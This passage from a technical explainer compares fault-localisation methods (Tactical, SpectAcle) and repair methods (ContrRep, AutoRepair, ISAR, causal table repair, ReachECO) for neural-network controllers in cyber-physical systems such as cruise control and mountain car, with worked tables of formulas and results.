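These six controllers are closer to what an engineer would face than any with a planted fault. Nobody knows which of their neurons are faulty, so Lyu and colleagues could not use knowledge of the faults to choose the lists, as they had in the SpectAcle repairs. They also could not calculate a detection score, which leaves the repairs as the only evidence that Tactical found anything useful.

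That evidence has the same weaknesses as the evidence from the SpectAcle repairs. None of the 18 repairs was compared with a repair of randomly chosen neurons, and the same tests were used to guide the search and to measure its success.

The larger steam condenser network comes close to providing the missing comparison. The positive differential did no better than chance there, yet the search repaired all three planted-fault versions of the network, which had passed 82%, 12% and 17% of their tests before repair. The lists for these three may have contained the altered neurons by chance. But if the neurons really were tied, the search succeeded with lists whose order had little to do with the fault.

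The search tool can even repair a network better when its list of suspect weights is less accurate. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues altered ten weights in each of four networks and gave the tool exactly those ten. The repairs raised the average safety rate of a cruise control network with 450 weights from 20% to 80.6%. When they added four unaltered weights to the list, the rate rose to 91.5%. The extra weights also improved the result for a fuel controller of the same size, from 71.6% to 82.6%, but worsened it for two larger networks. Lyu and colleagues explain the gains by noting that the tool tries more candidate solutions when the list is longer. A successful repair is therefore a poor measure of how precisely a tool located the fault.

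The best place to intervene can be different from the place where the fault is. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) presents a controller that adapts one of its layers while it runs, to compensate for a damaged actuator. The method chooses the layer by estimating each layer's causal effect on the tracking error, which is how far the controlled system strays from its target. The chosen layer need not contain a mistake, because the fault is in the actuator.

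### Why the best formula differs between the studies

Tarantula was the best of seven formulas with Tactical and the worst of five with SpectAcle. The studies come largely from the same team and use the same four plants. For Tactical, Lyu and colleagues suggest that the formula must take passing tests into account, as Tarantula does. For SpectAcle, they point to the importance of failing tests, which Kulczynski2 weights more heavily. Each explanation fits its own study, but neither explains why the results differ.

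The difference may come from how often the neurons and weights count as executed. With Tactical's low thresholds, many neurons probably count as executed in nearly every test. Suppose 27 of 100 tests fail. Neuron A counts as executed in all 100 tests, so its record does not distinguish failing tests from passing ones. Neuron B counts as executed in 16 of the failing tests and only some of the passing ones. The table shows how many passing tests can execute B before A ranks above it.

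| Formula | Most passing tests (of 73) with B still ranked above A | Place in the Tactical study | Place in the SpectAcle study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 43 | 1 | 5 |
| Jaccard | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Ochiai | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| D*, exponent 2 | 14 | 4 | – |
| Kulczynski2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| D*, exponent 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Op2 | A always ranks above B | 7 | – |

Op2, also called Naish2, scores a neuron as ef, the number of failing tests in which it is active, minus a number smaller than 1. A neuron that is inactive in even one failing test therefore cannot rank above one that is active in every test.

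The formulas in this example have the same order as in the Tactical study. Other numbers change the middle of the order, but Tarantula stays first and Op2 last. A formula that gives more active neurons higher scores would rank B below a large group of tied neurons like A.

In SpectAcle, by contrast, only the most influential weights count as executed at each inference, so many weights probably have very small counts. Suppose one weight is in the top $k$ for 1% of inferences in failing tests and 0.1% in passing tests, while another is there for 60% and 30%. With 27 failing tests, the first weight's 1% could come from about a quarter of a single run. Tarantula still scores the first weight 0.91 and the second 0.67, so it ranks what could be a brief coincidence above a steady difference. Kulczynski2 reverses the order, with scores of 0.40 and 0.51. It also favours weights that are influential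 everywhere, as most of the altered ones probably are.

This explanation is untested. One test would be to apply every formula to both tools' spectra on the same faulty controllers. The code and benchmarks for both studies are public, but nobody outside the team appears to have repeated either experiment.

Until then, an engineer should not carry a formula over from one tool to the other. The spectra offer some guidance. Tarantula is a good fit if most neurons or weights are executed in nearly every test, but a poor one if many are hardly ever executed. If the spectra do not settle the choice, Jaccard is reasonable, since it came second with Tactical and lost only narrowly to Kulczynski2 with SpectAcle.

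## Repairing a controller with and without a located fault

Once an engineer locates a fault in a block diagram, the repair is nearly done. If a Gain block is wrongly set to 0.4, for example, the engineer can look up the correct value in the specification. The specification doesn't give values for a neural network's weights, so a program has to try new values for a suspicious weight and rerun the tests. Localisation in a neural network therefore mainly shortens this search.

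Searching for a repair among ten weights takes far fewer simulated runs than searching among all of them. ContrRep, the search tool that Lyu and colleagues also used after SpectAcle and Tactical, keeps five candidate repairs for every weight on its list and improves them over 50 rounds. With ten weights and 100 tests, this takes 250,000 simulated runs, or about nine days on one processor at three seconds a run. With all 450 weights of a cruise control network that has three layers of 15 neurons, it would take 11.25 million runs, or more than a year. Any ten weights would reduce the number of runs as much, so finding the faulty ones is useful only if changing them works better than changing ten others.

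### Searching for new values

ContrRep needs the system's model, a requirement in STL, a test suite and a list of suspicious weights. A candidate repair gives each listed weight a new value, which must keep the sign of the old one and lie between half and twice its size. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a weight of -1 can move between -2 and -0.5, and a weight of 2 between 1 and 4. An evolutionary algorithm combines candidates into new ones and keeps those that pass more tests.

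The same example shows how ContrRep scores a candidate. The table gives the robustness of eight tests.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | -7 | -3 | -1 | -4 |
| Candidate | 7 | 3 | 2 | -4 | 1 | 4 | -3 | -2 |

The score rises from 4 to 5 because the candidate repairs tests 5 and 6 but breaks test 4. A candidate that repaired one test and broke none would also score 5, so ContrRep would not prefer it. This hardly mattered on the cruise controllers, because the repairs broke almost no passing tests. On the larger fuel controller, with two correct weights added to the list of ten faulty ones, the search repaired an average of 21 of the 65 failing tests and broke 12 of the 35 passing ones.

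A faster version skips tests whose results it can predict from others. It first runs the failing test that came closest to passing, and if that still fails, it assumes the other failing tests do too. It then runs the passing test that came closest to failing, and if that still passes, it assumes the other passing tests do too. In the example, it would run only tests 7 and 2 and give the candidate a score of 4, missing both repairs and the broken test. In the experiments, this reduced the number of runs to between 16% and 57% of the full number. The repaired controllers usually passed somewhat fewer tests, and in one case the average fell from 72.9% to 50.7%.

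The limits on the new values also mean that ContrRep can seldom restore the original weights. Lyu and colleagues created faults by drawing new values at random from the network's range of weights. If the old and new values were both spread evenly over a range symmetric around zero, half of the altered weights would have the wrong sign, and half of the rest would be wrong by more than a factor of two. ContrRep could then restore only a quarter of the altered weights, and could restore all ten altered weights in about one faulty controller in a million. Real weights are not spread so evenly, but most of the successful repairs must have worked by setting wrong weights to values that cancel one another's effects.

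### Finding better actions and retraining

Other methods don't need a list of weights. *AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song et al., 2023) first works out what the controller should have done, then retrains the whole network. The first step makes up for the lack of a known correct answer for each control action.

For every failing run, AutoRepair finds when the violation begins and ends. It then searches for a stretch of replacement actions that starts no later than the violation. Six numbers describe this stretch: its start and end times, and four points connected by straight lines. The search favours actions that satisfy the requirement and stay close to the original ones. The simulator reruns the test with the replacement actions, returning control to the network when they end, and the process repeats until the whole run passes. AutoRepair then adds the states and actions of the corrected run to the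 training data. For the car that brakes a tenth of a second too late, a suitable replacement would start braking a little earlier.

The search usually finds several replacements that work. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways to choose among them: taking the one that only just satisfies the requirement, taking the one closest to the original actions, and picking one at random. The table gives the safety rate in per cent on 1,000 new tests.

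| Controller (neurons per layer) | Before repair | Just satisfies | Closest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (10, 10, 10) | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control (30, 30, 30) | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel (15, 15, 15) | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel (30, 30, 30) | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank (5, 5, 5) | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank (15, 15, 15) | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

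Six of the 18 retrained controllers were less safe than the originals. In the worst case, the smaller cruise controller went from failing 26 tests to 240. Lyu and colleagues suggest that poor retraining may be one cause. Another could be that the corrections contradict one another. Braking hard at 1.8 seconds and braking briefly at the start can both prevent the same violation, so similar runs may supply different actions for the same state, and a network that learns from both may choose an action between the two.

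An engineer can guard against this by retraining with all three rules and keeping the best result. For all six controllers, the rule that did best on the 10,000 runs used for retraining also did best on the new tests. The drawback is computing time. Correcting the 318 failing runs of the smaller cruise controller took 35 hours, and correcting the 1,800 failing runs of the larger one took almost 12 days.

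Block diagrams are easy to debug partly because engineers have intended values to compare actual values against. AutoRepair provides an intended value for the network's output, but not for its weights.

### What a repair can break

*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of several kinds of repair on two small controllers. One steers an underwater vehicle along a pipe, and the other drives a car out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

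They divided the possible starting states into small regions and used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that every run from a region meets the requirement. For the mountain car, it succeeded on 366 of 900 regions. They then trained the network to imitate successful runs that an optimisation program had computed. This repaired only 4.8% of the failing regions when they changed just the last layer and 6.7% when they changed all the layers. In both cases, about nine in ten of the verified regions no longer passed verification. Changing only the last layer therefore did not confine the effects to the failing regions. The training data were unusually poor, since the optimisation program had found only two successful runs, and on the underwater vehicle all the verified regions still passed after the same two methods were used. But reinforcement learning, which did not depend on those runs,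 had the same problem on the mountain car. One variant repaired 23.9% of the failing regions, but 89.1% of the verified regions no longer passed.

The car may still be safe after a proof is lost, because the verifier rejects some safe regions. But the engineer no longer has the guarantee that existed before the repair.

Overriding the network's actions at run time, without changing the network itself, was no safer. On the mountain car, the override that Lu and colleagues tested disrupted 41.8% of the sampled runs that had succeeded and rescued 3.1% of those that had failed.

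Their own method, ISAR, adds small random amounts to the network's weights and biases and scores the result by

$$\text{mean of } \rho \text{ over failing starts} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean of } \log \rho \text{ over protected starts}$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness of a run and $\lambda$ sets how much protection counts. The logarithm falls steeply as a protected run approaches failure. ISAR usually keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it so that the search does not get stuck. It rejects any change that makes a protected run fail. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023), the earlier paper on the method, compares it with a version that protects nothing:

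| | Underwater vehicle: proofs lost (of 141) | Underwater vehicle: regions repaired (of 896) | Mountain car: proofs lost (of 366) | Mountain car: regions repaired (of 523) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAR | 0 | 730 | 0 | 123 |
| Without protection | 9 | 730 | 29 | 189 |

A region counts as repaired if none of 100 sampled starts in it fails, which is weaker than a proof. Protection did not reduce the number of repairs on the underwater vehicle, but it reduced the number on the mountain car by about a third.

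Repair does not need a located fault. The underwater vehicle's network has about 1,100 weights, and ISAR repaired four fifths of its failing regions without identifying any weight as faulty. It limited the damage by checking the controller's behaviour in each region. That check requires an engineer to locate the failures in another sense, by knowing in which situations the controller works and in which it fails.

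### Locating the fault in a table of actions

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) searches for this kind of location directly, by identifying which of a controller's responses caused a failure without examining its weights. The paper's example is a mountain-car network that does not reach the top within 110 steps.

They first copy the network into a table. The table divides position into 18 intervals and velocity into 14, which gives 252 cells, and assigns one of 20 levels of drive to each cell. The cells must be small enough for the table to fail in the same way as the network. Next, they try random actions in the table until one version reaches the top. They then move this version's actions gradually back towards the original ones, keeping each step that does not bring the failure back. The cells that still differ at the end are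 the cause under the Halpern–Pearl conditions, and their new actions are the repair.

The cause turned out to be 153 of the 252 cells, more than half of the controller's behaviour. This seems larger than the conditions allow, because they require that no smaller set would be enough. A run of 110 steps passes through at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the changed cells have no effect on the repaired run, and an engineer could change them back.

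Lu and colleagues suggest that if no random table works, the cause lies elsewhere, for example in another component. After 3,838 failures in a row, they can be 95% confident that at most one table in a thousand would succeed. But there are $20^{252}$ possible tables, or roughly $10^{328}$, so a vast number could still work.

The table restores two properties of a block diagram: a run uses only some of the cells, and an engineer can say what each cell does, such as "push left when rolling left near the bottom". But the repair applies to a single starting state. The method also suits only controllers with few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of cells. Three inputs with 18 intervals each give 5,832 cells.

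### Controllers built from cells

In November 2026, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues presented ReachECO in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. ReachECO repairs controllers that consist of such cells from the start. These are differentiable weightless controllers, whose main parts are small lookup tables. Each table stores one output bit for each of the 64 combinations of six input bits. Gradients guide the training, as in an ordinary network, but the finished controller is a digital circuit.

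The circuit first compares each input with a series of thresholds. States that fall between the same thresholds produce the same comparison results, so the circuit returns the same action for all of them. Kresse and colleagues call such a group of states a policy cell.

Cells make the controller easier to verify. ReachECO starts with boxes that contain all the allowed starting states. For each box, it looks up the action and computes a larger box that is certain to contain every state the plant could reach by the next step. It splits this larger box at cell boundaries and repeats the process. If no box ever contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe.

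When a box does touch one, ReachECO looks for a different action in the last cell before the failure, but by then it is often too late to prevent the failure. In the late-braking example, the car has already been braking fully for 42 control actions when the violation begins. ReachECO would go back one step and look for an action that allows two safe steps, then go back another and look for three, until it reached the action at 1.8 seconds. The definition of a cause could not single out this action, but ReachECO would choose it because it changes the latest action for which it can find a safe continuation, and goes back further only if repairs conflict.

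Two repairs conflict if they need different actions in the same cell, because a cell can have only one action. A solver then looks for a combination that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If it finds none, ReachECO goes back further for some of the repairs.

Going back many steps takes a lot of computation because, with 11 possible actions, 11 steps allow up to $11^{11}$, or about 285 billion, sequences. ReachECO therefore records states from which it has proved that failure is unavoidable and then treats them as unsafe. For cruise control with starting gaps of up to 30, this reduced the average time from 163 seconds to 29. With gaps of up to 100, the search was still too deep, so Kresse and colleagues allowed only full braking as a replacement action.

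The finished repair is a small additional circuit:

$$\pi'(x) = \pi_0(x) + \sum_{q} g_q(x)\,\Delta_q$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original controller, $g_q(x)$ is 1 if the state $x$ lies in the repaired cell $q$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_q$ is the correction for that cell. The original circuit already computes the threshold comparisons, so the patch only needs to detect the combination of results that identifies $q$ and add the stored value $\Delta_q$. The controller's output in every other cell is unchanged.

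Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always terminates and that any controller it returns is safe for the number of steps checked, or forever if the set of reachable states has stopped growing. If ReachECO tries every action and the solver has enough time, it finds a repair whenever one exists under its own approximation of the plant. Otherwise it may return "unknown" even when a repair exists. These results assume that the boxes include every state the real plant could reach.

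### What the patches achieved

| Task | Controllers | Time for repair and verification | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC (cruise control) | 5 | 19 seconds on average | 12.6% on average |
| Docking2D (docking manoeuvre) | 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | 0, 5 and 3,309 |
| Car2D (car avoiding two obstacles) | 1 | 42 seconds | 39 |

All nine controllers passed verification after repair. The cruise control task is easier than the one in the SpectAcle experiments, because the car in front keeps a constant speed and the only requirement is not to hit it. The average reward of the repaired cruise controllers also rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

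Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with repeated retraining on the failures that a verifier found. When both methods were given the hopeless states in advance, retraining changed the action in 96.9% of the cells and ReachECO in 8.2%. Another form of retraining was given only the information that a collision was unsafe, as ReachECO was in the table, and it did not make any controller safe in all its test runs. A local patch for an ordinary ReLU network changed less than ReachECO, 1.2%, but that network was safer to begin with. The verifier could not handle the patched network, so nobody has proved it safe.

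Controllers built from lookup tables seem to perform almost as well as ordinary networks. In the docking task, an ordinary network with tanh neurons reached a reward of 3.10, while the three weightless controllers reached 3.07, 2.99 and 3.00 before repair. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

A patched cell is not always a faulty one. The Car2D controller did not fail in any of 1,000 simulated runs, yet it failed verification at the third step. Some of the 39 cells that ReachECO changed lie where the car almost never goes. They may contain a rare failure that the simulations missed, or the boxes may have been too large. The same applies to the docking controller with five changed cells, which also passed all its simulated runs.

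Cells provide most of what block-level localisation relies on. Only some of them act in any given run, each has an action with a physical meaning, and the search finds which actions are acceptable in each cell. But a cell doesn't show why its action was wrong. Suppose a classic controller brakes too late because a Gain block is set to 1.23 instead of 1.4. In a table of cells, this one mistake would appear as a band of wrong actions, each with its own correction. On the cruise controllers, the patched cells do lie close to the boundary beyond which a collision is unavoidable, so an engineer could tell from a map of them that the controllers brake too late. But the map doesn't show why they learned to do so, and a controller retrained on the same data might make the same mistake.

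Engineers must also choose this kind of controller before training and have a reliable model of the plant. ReachECO cannot patch an existing ReLU network in this way. The number of cells is also a problem, since the docking controller already has more than 330 million. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to systems with more dimensions the most important challenge.

### Simpler programs in place of the network

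An engineer with an existing network can train a simpler program to imitate it, such as a few linear controllers with a rule for switching between them. Unlike the network, this program has branches and gains with physical units. If it makes a car accelerate harder as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks, the engineer can see that a gain has the wrong sign. But the network has no such gain to correct, so the engineer still has to retrain it or replace it with the program.

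An imitation can match nearly all of a network's actions and still lack its fault. In the late-braking example, the network computes 61 actions before the violation. An imitation that brakes at 1.8 seconds instead of 1.9 would match 60 of them (98%) but pass the test that the network fails, so an engineer who searched the imitation for the fault would not find it.

A learned decision tree suits the classic methods better. It asks a series of questions, such as whether the gap is below 47 metres, and each path ends in an action. Different tests take different paths, which is what SimFL needs, and the thresholds are in metres. For closing speeds of up to 15 metres per second, the engineer can even calculate what they should be. With a car in front that keeps its speed, full braking must begin at a gap of

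$$10 + \frac{v^2}{6} \text{ metres}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed. This ranges from 10 metres to 47.5.

A tree that compares one input at a time with a threshold can only approximate this curve in steps. A tree with five equal steps in the gap would be easy to read but would sometimes brake 7.5 metres too early. Reducing that error to one metre would take 38 steps, and a controller with more inputs would need many more.

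A program can also learn a formula instead of a tree. If it found the formula above, the engineer could check both numbers, because 10 is the required gap and 6 is twice the car's strongest braking. This would also restore the intended values, but the result would be a classic controller again. It would help only where such a short formula can replace the network.
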